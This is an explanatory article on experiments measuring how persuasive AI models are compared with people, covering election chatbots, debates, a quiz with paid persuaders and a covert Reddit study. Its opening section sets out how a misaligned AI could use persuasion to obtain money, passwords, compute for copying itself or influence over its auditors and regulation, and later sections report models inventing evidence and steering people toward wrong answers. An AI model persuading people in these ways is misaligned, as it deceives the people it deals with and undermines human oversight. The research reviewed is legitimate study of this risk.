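# How persuasive AI is compared with people, and what the experiments say about takeover risk

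## What do persuasion experiments measure, and why do they matter for takeover risk?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. It mostly involves large language models, programs that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which they randomly assign people to encounter a persuasive AI or not, then compare the two groups. Much of this work concerns elections, advertising and fraud, but some of it responds to a more drastic worry, that an AI system could gain power by persuading people.

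Researchers define persuasion and related terms differently. In their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion as any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. Most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair argument with a slanted choice of facts, and the line between the two is hard to draw.

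### From persuasion to power

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Jones and Bergen give the example of a model whose trainers mean to reward it for being helpful but in practice reward it for seeming helpful. A takeover is an AI system gaining power over people's affairs that they cannot take back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, loss of control, for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

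The usual argument linking misalignment to takeover is called instrumental convergence. Power and resources generally help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is (*Misalignment or misuse?*, 2025), so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to accumulate them. How likely this is remains in dispute. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

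Taking power by force requires weapons, machines or control of infrastructure, but an AI system with none of these might still persuade people to act for it. Jones and Bergen list what persuasion could obtain: money, people's time, permissions, passwords, access to computers on which the system could run copies of itself, and a better public reputation than it deserves. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a persuasive AI could also push politics towards more data centres and less regulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mention that an AI could target its own auditors. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, describes a slower process that involves no plot. If machines hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs may come to follow the machines'.

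Some of these schemes need only one or two people in the right posts, such as an engineer who opens a network connection. Others need support from many people, which is harder to get. The AI would have to get a message in front of them and hold their attention. It would have to change their minds, and the change would have to last until it mattered. People would then have to act on their new opinion by voting, paying, signing or breaking a rule. They would also have to act together, since a million scattered sympathisers can remain politically harmless.

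Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the work of John Zaller. The losses at each step multiply. If one person in ten answers a message and one in ten of those changes sides, a thousand messages yield ten converts (the figures are invented). An AI can skip changing minds if it finds people who already agree and gets them to act, which is called mobilization.

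Most persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds. Fewer follow participants for weeks or record what they do. Because participants are paid to take part, the experiments also don't measure whether a persuader could reach them otherwise.

### How a typical experiment runs

Several of the largest studies are by Kobi Hackenburg and various colleagues. Hackenburg works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 76,977 British adults, with a procedure close to the standard one.

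Participants come from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Each passes a short writing test, agrees to take part, gives some basic facts about themselves and is randomly assigned one political issue. For the first measurement, participants rate their agreement with a position on that issue from 0 to 100 on three similar questions, and explain their opinion in a text box.

Software then randomly assigns each participant to a condition. Some have a persuasive conversation, a text chat of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side. Others read a static message of about 200 words that argues for the same side, and they can't reply. A control group gets no persuasion. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions again on the same scale and is debriefed.

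In large groups, random assignment spreads age, party, stubbornness and mood about evenly, so a difference between the groups at the end comes from the treatment. The control group is necessary because people's ratings can change without any persuasion, as they think again or read the question differently the second time. Many studies use an active control, in which participants chat with an AI about something neutral. The topics in one study were fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. This makes the groups similar in the time they spend and the novelty of talking to a machine. But only the persuaded group has a partner pushing in one direction, and participants eager to please the researchers can see which direction that is.

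An experiment with human persuaders adds a matching step. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues had people and models log in to the same site, where software paired each arriving persuadee (the person being persuaded) with a human or a model. Persuadees did not learn which they had. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from passing off an AI's text as their own.

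A persuasive chat will look more effective than it is if irritated opponents quit it more often than they quit the neutral chat. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment, and Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses as though none of these people had changed their opinion.

Large persuasion studies are also generally preregistered: before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the outcome and the analysis. This stops them from trying twenty analyses and reporting the one that came out well. The plan rarely covers everything in a paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared effects on opinions with effects on actions as an exploratory analysis in one experiment, then preregistered the same comparison for the next. The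 later test deserves more trust because it was preregistered.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Average rating before | Average rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat with an AI | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Neutral chat (control) | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 12, because it would have included two points of movement that happened without the AI.

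The two groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating, so researchers usually fit a regression such as $\text{after} = a + b \cdot \text{before} + \tau \cdot \text{treated}$, where *treated* is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. The coefficient $\tau$ estimates the persuasive effect, which is the average difference in final ratings between two people who gave the same first rating when only one of them has the persuasive conversation.

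A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much chance could have distorted the estimate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, and each group has 500 people, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{20^2/500 + 20^2/500} \approx 1.26$. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7.5 to 12.5 points. With only 50 people in each group, it would run from about 2 to 18, too wide to show whether the effect was trivial or huge. Adjusting for the first rating narrows the interval, because much of the spread comes from differences that existed before the experiment. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that paid volunteers differ from everyone else.

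Dividing the effect by the standard deviation gives a standardized effect size, here 10/20 = 0.5. Researchers use it to compare results from different scales, such as a 0–100 rating and a seven-point one. The same ten-point effect would have a standardized size of only 0.25 in a sample with more varied opinions and a standard deviation of 40.

The average change also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose half of the 500 people in the persuaded group start at 30, against the policy, and half at 70, in favour, and ignore the two points of drift. If the AI moves everyone up by ten points, opponents end at 40 and supporters at 80, so nobody changes sides. If it instead moves 125 opponents from 30 to 70 and leaves the other 375 people unchanged, the average still rises by ten points, but the share in favour rises from 50 to 75 percent. Only the second change would affect the vote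 in a referendum, and an AI seeking recruits might also gain more from a few complete conversions than from a small shift in everyone.

Experiments cannot fully separate such cases, because each person goes through only one condition and nobody can observe how they would have answered in the other. Researchers can partly separate them by reporting the share of people who cross the midpoint, or by analysing initial opponents separately. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, persuasion that moved an index of opinions by about a third of a point on a five-point scale raised support for the main policy by some 13 percentage points.

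A percentage point means different things in different experiments. On a rating scale, it is a distance along the scale. In a petition experiment, it is a share of people, so ten points means ten more signatures per hundred participants. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it is a share of a £1 bonus, so one point is an extra penny per person. Ratios, which abstracts often report, can also mislead. An AI with an effect of 10 points is 4 points ahead of a human with an effect of 6, but 67 percent more persuasive.

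### Compared with whom

Comparing an AI with a control group can show that it persuades people, but not whether it does so better than the humans and advertisements already competing for their attention. Chen and colleagues complain that most earlier studies of AI conversations did not include human persuaders for comparison.

The result of a persuasion experiment depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. Strangers on an internet forum argue unpaid and without preparation. Crowd workers, who take small online jobs, have a modest incentive. In the 2026 contest, ordinary Prolific workers earned £12 an hour as persuaders, with a £10 bonus for the top 10%. The professional canvassers in the same project earned £140 an hour, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and received the issues a week in advance. An AI that beats the crowd workers may not beat the canvassers. The format can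 also favour one side. Chen and colleagues compared a live chatbot with recorded videos and campaign advertisements. That comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot argues better than a person in conversation.

An AI that is only as persuasive as gifted people might pose less takeover risk, because societies have long lived with such people and may already have defences against them. But a model can write far faster than a person and at very low cost, which Jones and Bergen treat as a danger separate from the quality of its arguments. Even a system no better than an average canvasser could hold a vast number of conversations at once.

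### Ratings, votes and acts

Some studies ask readers which of two messages seems more persuasive, instead of measuring whether the messages change their minds. This is a poor substitute, because the messages people judge persuasive are often not the ones that shift opinions. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing a risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such judgements.

A true before-and-after rating is better evidence, but moving a slider from 45 to 55 takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to anything. People vote in private, perhaps months later, choosing among fixed options after hearing from rival campaigns. We therefore don't know how many votes a ten-point rise in agreement with a policy would produce.

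Actions are harder to record than opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded them using real petitions. A participant who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, accept future emails from the organization and click to sign, and the researchers counted only those who finished. A person who already backed the cause may sign after the conversation without any change of opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would count that conversation as a failure. Other people change their minds but do nothing about it. Signing a petition is still a low-stakes act, as the researchers acknowledge, with far less at stake than handing over a password or defying an employer.

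## How far do AI-written messages and AI conversations move political opinions and votes?

The early experiments on AI and political opinion used static messages, and tested whether a model's text moved readers more than a neutral text, or as much as one written by a person. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) was among the first, and circulated as a preprint in 2023. It reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people in all, on policies that included a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, which divide Americans sharply by party. People who read the model's messages changed their views more than the control group did. The shifts were a few points on a 0–100 scale, roughly the same as for messages written by ordinary people.

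Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, set AI a harder test by comparing it with real propagandists. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia or Iran, each built around one claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. They then had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims. Among the 8,221 American adults in the study, about 24 percent of those who had read no article on a claim agreed with it, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or threw out weak drafts, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals.

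Goldstein and colleagues found a jump of about 20 points, far larger than anything Bai and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Goldstein's team counted the share of people who agreed with an obscure factual claim, and for many readers the article was probably the only thing they had ever read about it. Bai's team measured opinions on issues such as gun control, which people form over years of argument, so one more text adds little.

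Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own comparison in 2024, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers collected arguments of about 250 words from people and from several generations of Claude. They then had 3,832 participants rate their support for a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading one argument. The researchers mostly picked topics on which people had not yet taken sides, such as rules for space exploration. Each generation of Claude scored higher than the one before, and the arguments of the newest, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human ones in persuasiveness. Most readers moved by one point or not at all. Of the four prompts the researchers tried, the one that allowed the model to invent evidence produced the most persuasive arguments.

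In all three studies, AI text was about as persuasive as human text. But readers couldn't reply in any of them, and in two the human writers were ordinary people with no training in persuasion. Later experiments changed both conditions.

### Talking and reading

You would expect a conversation to persuade better than a leaflet, because the persuader can learn the other person's objections and answer them. In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word static message with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 52 percent more persuasive with its successor, GPT-4.5.

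*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no such gain in two smaller studies on controversial American issues. It tested two explanations of why people change their minds. One is that messages work better when they are tailored to the reader. The other is that people move further when they think an argument through for themselves, which a back-and-forth exchange should encourage. Neither the tailored messages nor the interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

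The two results may not conflict. "Not clearly more persuasive" means that a study could not detect a difference, which is a weaker finding than ruling one out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a static message moves opinion by 3 points and that ratings have a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for people's first answers. A conversation that worked 41 percent better would beat the message by only 1.23 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about $2 \times 15^2 \times (2.8/1.23)^2 \approx 2{,}330$ people in each group. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of participants and could detect a difference of this size.

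The studies also used different issues. Argyle and colleagues chose controversies where Americans had already heard most of the arguments, so a longer exchange may have added little. Hackenburg and colleagues drew on 707 British political issues, and few people could have had settled views on all of them.

The British comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. A chat of up to ten turns gives people more to read than a 200-word message and keeps their attention for longer. In later election experiments that used three-round chats, participants typed about 32 words in their first message in the United States, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. Most of the text in these chats comes from the model. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the amount of argument people read, and measuring that part would require a static message as long as the conversation. The distinction matters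 little to a campaign, since the chat gets people to read all that text, but it matters more for predicting what would happen if people lost interest after the first reply.

### Three national elections

Opinions about candidates should be harder to move than opinions about policies, especially in a presidential race. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), which covers the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *Nature* published the study with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, so readers can see which doubts the researchers answered and which they conceded.

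Researchers recruited 2,306 people for the American experiment from two paid survey panels in late August and early September 2024. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), said how likely they were to vote, and named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Software then randomly assigned each person to an AI model arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages about the chosen topic, which took around eight minutes.

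The researchers told the model to raise support for its assigned candidate, and to make people more likely to vote if they already favoured that candidate and less likely if they favoured the opponent. They also told it to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, to use analogies and metaphors, and to begin by gently acknowledging the person's views. They gave it the person's answers to the opening questions.

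Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but accounts differ on what else they knew. A press summary from Nature Asia describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the methods text that Lin and colleagues quote to their referees, the survey told people that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Most people probably noticed within a message or two which side the model was on. The neutral label could still matter, because a campaign's own chatbot would not have a reputation for neutrality. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it did worse with people who had been led to think it politically biased.

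The Canadian and Polish experiments followed the same plan with a few changes. Every participant discussed a policy issue, because policy had worked better than personality in the American trial. The models no longer tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The researchers used versions of GPT and DeepSeek in both countries, plus Llama in Canada, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were. The Canadian contest was between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish one was between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

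| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference, 0–100 scale (95% interval) | Gap in share voting for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | Gap in share voting for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 points | 6.3 points |

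The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the participants whose model had the standard instructions. All the figures are differences between people who talked to one candidate's model and people who talked to the other's. None of the three election experiments had a control group that talked about something neutral, so a 10-point gap does not mean that one model moved people by 10 points. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to his model and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to his. In Poland, the shift was 5.2 points in each direction. A campaign should expect about half the reported gap if it runs a chatbot and its opponent does not.

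These before-and-after changes may include some drift. Drift shared by both groups would cancel out when the two models are compared, but the effect of participants wanting to please the researchers would not, because it would move each group in the direction its own model was pushing.

Referees asked whether such shifts would change any votes, since someone who goes from 100 to 98 will vote as before. Lin and colleagues answered with a separate question, which asked participants how they would vote if the election were today and let them choose a third candidate or not vote. The table gives the differences. Among Canadians and Poles who had not initially supported the model's candidate, the share who said they would now vote for that candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. The analysis of this question was exploratory in the American study but preregistered in the Canadian and Polish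 ones, which found effects in the same direction.

These are stated intentions from people who had just spent eight minutes reading one side's case. The researchers debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it, so they couldn't check how anyone actually voted. When they contacted the Americans again more than a month later, about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained.

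The attempts to affect turnout only partly worked. In the American trial, supporters of either candidate said they were about 2.5 points more likely to vote after talking to a model on their side. Conversations meant to discourage the other side's supporters from voting had no measurable effect. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters were significantly more likely to vote after talking to their own side's model than after talking to the opponent's, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters were. The supplement does report rises of more than 5 points among Canadians who began less than certain to vote. But people chosen for a low first answer tend to give a higher one the second time, with or without a chatbot, and Lin and colleagues use the same effect to explain why Poles who began at 100 later gave lower answers.

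The American effect may have been so much smaller because many participants were already at 0 or 100, so a model on their own side could not move them further, and because nearly everyone had heard a great deal about Trump. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed to a conflict in the instructions, since a model had to win a Harris supporter over to Trump while also discouraging that person from voting. Lin and colleagues agreed that this may have reduced the effect, and also suggested that voters may be easier to shift in a system with more than two parties. The Canadian and Polish trials cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed from the American one in country, instructions and topic all at once.

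### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In the week before the American election, Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise and regulate psychedelics. Most people had presumably thought less about psychedelics policy than about Trump, and the effects were larger.

The researchers sorted participants by their first answer. Among 99 strong opponents of legalisation, those who talked with a model arguing for it ended 14.8 points more favourable than a control group. Among 209 strong supporters, a model arguing against legalisation moved opinion 5.6 points the other way, also compared with a control group. The 193 people in between talked with a model arguing for one side or the other, and those two groups ended 22.7 points apart. That gap again combines the effects of two opposed models, so it is harder to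 interpret than the first two results. Those two estimates are also imprecise because the groups are small. The interval for the strong opponents runs from 6 to 24 points.

The conversations also shifted people's views on drug legalisation in general in the same direction, by smaller amounts, but did not measurably change their views on cannabis. This suggests that people took in the arguments about psychedelics and did not simply become more agreeable.

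### The comparison with advertising

Effects like these are usually compared with those of political advertising. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study in *Nature*, estimate that advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and conclude that AI persuasion works on a different scale. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, an article for general readers, writes that chatbots often outperform television advertisements.

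Lin and colleagues compared their results with earlier estimates of advertising's effects rather than testing advertisements themselves. Those estimates usually come from experiments that compare people who saw an advertisement with people who saw nothing political, so the comparable American figure is the effect of one model, about 1.4 points if the two models were equally persuasive. That is only somewhat more than a typical advertisement achieves, and the conversation took eight minutes, compared with about thirty seconds for an advertisement. The researchers told a referee that the effects were "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the American race. In Canada and Poland, each model's effect was around 5 points, much further above that of a typical advertisement. But estimates of how well advertising works come largely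 from American campaigns, and advertisements might also do better with Canadians or Poles.

One referee thought the difference from older methods would disappear once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, since the supplement contains more than 40 statistical models. Lin and colleagues replied that they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes per experiment, but they later added the correction and dropped one minor claim as a result, about a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of psychedelics. They also pointed out that the correction affects how confident one should be that an effect exists, without making the estimate of the effect smaller, so the referee was wrong to expect the numbers to converge with those for advertising.

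The same referee worried that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot for a survey payment may be more open to it than the average voter. The researchers conceded this, and wrote that getting people, especially opponents, to talk to such a chatbot would be a major challenge for a campaign. Their exploratory analyses give some support to this worry, since people who trusted AI more moved further and people more involved in politics moved less. Of the 2,457 Americans who answered the opening questions, 151 left before the end. Dropout rates were similar for the two candidates' models, but the software saved only complete conversations, so nobody knows what the chatbot had said to the people who left.

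### A model without facts

The first version of the study covered only the United States, and referees complained that it could not explain why the conversations worked. The researchers had found that models which used more facts and evidence persuaded people more, but this was a correlation, and a model may produce more evidence for people who are already interested. So in Canada and Poland they added conditions that barred the model from using a particular strategy, to see how the effect changed.

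When the models had to argue without facts and evidence, the gap between the two candidates' models fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, Nawrocki's model did not move Poles overall, and it moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski.

For this condition, Lin and colleagues told the model not to use rationality, counterevidence or critical thinking, and to discuss a candidate's qualifications without specific facts. One referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing", couldn't imagine a sensible answer and asked for examples. Lin and colleagues supplied some, including a fluent but empty answer in which the model compares Carney to an experienced captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a gardener who knows how to keep the economy healthy.

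The researchers interpret the result as evidence that people respond to facts even when the facts favour the other side, contrary to a long line of psychological theory in which partisans dismiss unwelcome evidence. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that opponents moved more than supporters. But besides using fewer facts, the restricted model anticipated far fewer objections and did much less to make people think, by the researchers' own count, while it told more stories and did more to build rapport. The experiment shows that metaphors and warmth persuade much less than reasoned argument, but it can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning around them.

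Polish participants also talked with a model that was told only which candidate to support, with no advice on how to persuade. It performed about as well as the model with carefully written instructions and used nearly the same approach, except that it told fewer stories. Stopping the model from personalizing its arguments made no significant difference either. Both comparisons are rough, and the data don't rule out that the plain instruction cut the model's effect by more than half. If the result holds, though, anyone with access to a capable model can get most of its persuasive power just by asking it to persuade.

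### Accuracy

The models made false claims despite instructions to stick to facts, and made more of them when arguing for candidates on the right. Lin and colleagues had another AI system, from the search company Perplexity, rate the accuracy of the models' statements from 0 to 100, and checked its ratings against those of a politically balanced group of people. Models arguing for Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki scored lower than models arguing for their opponents. To test whether this was specific to the system used in the American trial, the researchers generated opening messages for Harris and Trump with 12 different models. The pro-Trump messages were less accurate across these models.

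The ratings also penalise claims that aren't plainly false. In one conversation, the model claimed that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had produced strong growth, which proved his competence. Perplexity marked this down because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. In another, it marked down a claim that Harris had been unwavering on healthcare and immigration, because she had changed her position on several such issues. One referee had asked whether statements like these are facts or opinions, and the first example looks more like a one-sided argument than an error. A fact-checker that penalises one-sidedness has to decide what a fair account would be, and AI systems may have political leanings of their own. The balanced human raters reduce this problem but don't remove it. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the gap comes from the models, which may have more accurate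 information about one side than the other.

False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. The models for right-wing candidates were less accurate than their opponents but no more persuasive, and in the American trial, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about personality. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody randomly assigned models to be accurate or inaccurate, and a model may make more mistakes on topics, or with people, where persuasion is harder. When Anthropic's researchers told a model that it could make things up, its arguments became more persuasive.

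## Does an AI out-argue ordinary people in debates and online forums?

The election experiments compared one AI model with another, so they can't show whether a person given the same eight minutes would have moved voters more or less. To find out, researchers need to test human persuaders under the same rules as the model.

### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans recruited through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then matched each person with another participant or with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also picked one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms, and assigned the two sides at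 random. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, spent about ten minutes exchanging openings, rebuttals and conclusions, and then rated it again. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's personal details, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had details about them had 81.2 percent higher odds (interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent) of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without such details. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, for example, 30 of every 100 people who debate a human end above some point on the scale, their odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, or about 44 people in 100. That is a large increase, but much smaller than 81 percent more people.

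Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a win rate. When GPT-4 with personal details and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This is the odds of 1.812 in another form, since $1.812/(1 + 1.812) \approx 0.644$. The win rate leaves out ties, which must be common on a five-point scale. If three comparisons in ten were ties, GPT-4 would win 45 of every 100, the human would win 25, and 30 would be ties. A simpler regression put GPT-4's advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or nine points on a 0–100 scale.

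The human opponents were a weak baseline. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move toward the side they had argued for themselves. Someone who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may persuade himself, and his opponent has to overcome that too. On balance, the human opponents didn't. They earned the same €2.50 whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many were probably defending positions they didn't hold. Arguing against their own beliefs seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because GPT-4's advantage remained among opponents who believed what they were arguing, though that sample was small.

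The result for GPT-4 without the personal details is much less certain. Its odds were 21.9 percent higher than a human's, with an interval from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher. Salvi and colleagues describe this as on par with humans, but GPT-4 could have been somewhat worse or a great deal better.

GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the personal details, but the experiment can't rule out that the details made no difference. The article originally said they helped, based on a direct test of GPT-4 with the details against GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because the test contained a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with an interval from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher. The researchers still write that GPT-4 uses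 personal information more effectively than humans do, but to support that they would first need to show that the information helped GPT-4.

About three in four of the people who faced GPT-4 correctly said afterwards that their opponent was an AI, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Salvi and colleagues suggest that conceding a point to a machine may be easier than conceding it to a person, but people may also have taken unusually good arguments as a sign of an AI. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the main result.

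### Paid persuaders in a quiz

People may argue half-heartedly when nothing depends on it, so paying them to persuade might close the gap with AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, with 1,242 people from Prolific. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. One group of 180 took the quiz alone. Half of the other quiz takers were paired with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human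 or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

The researchers measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing.

| Persuader steered towards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer (all questions) | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

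All three differences are statistically significant. But compliance overstates persuasion, because many quiz takers would have chosen the same answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent of the questions right, so a persuader who said nothing would appear to get high compliance when assigned the right answer. Comparing accuracy with the solo group corrects for this. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders shifted it by 7.8 points in each direction. Each question had two options, so compliance with a persuader who argues for the right answer should equal accuracy. The paper's figures for the two differ by several points, so the differences between groups are safer to rely on than the absolute figures.

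Claude's lead over humans was largest when both recommended wrong answers, which is the more worrying result for anyone concerned about manipulation. Claude had less room to outdo humans when both recommended the right answer, since most people accept it anyway. Even so, people rejected Claude's misleading advice more often than they followed it.

Despite the money on offer, the human persuaders wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain the gap in persuasion. The most consistent was Claude's greater use of words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". The researchers didn't randomly assign these words, so they may only be correlated with something else that persuades people.

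A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found a weaker result. The researchers recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions common to both. Compliance was 62.6 percent with DeepSeek and 59.3 percent with humans, which is not a significant difference. DeepSeek was better than the humans at steering people towards wrong answers (34.7 percent against 28.2 percent), but not towards right ones. Because participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, differences between the two samples could account for gaps of this size.

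Liu and colleagues also found that the models' influence faded from question to question, while compliance with the human persuaders stayed level. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than compliance with humans, but it fell by about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead and lost about 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the tenth question.

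Most of the decline came on questions where the model was arguing for the wrong answer. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right one, later compliance with Claude was 60.5 percent rather than 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people who catch an AI giving bad advice trust it less afterwards, and that they don't react this way to a person. The quiz made bad advice unusually easy to catch, because about half of the persuader's advice was wrong and people sometimes knew the answer already. If an AI gave good advice almost every time and misled people only when it mattered, they would have few chances to learn to distrust it.

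### The covert experiment on Reddit

Salvi and Liu paid people to take part in their experiments. On r/changemyview, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, even partly. The forum therefore seems to offer people who came on their own and report changing their minds in public, which the paid experiments lack.

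According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from r/changemyview. OpenAI used a downloaded copy, so the people who wrote the posts never saw the models' replies and couldn't award them a delta, and someone else had to judge whether the replies were persuasive.

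A team at the University of Zurich, whose members asked to remain anonymous, tested AI comments on the live forum instead. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. The team did not tell the forum's users or moderators. It described its method and results in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

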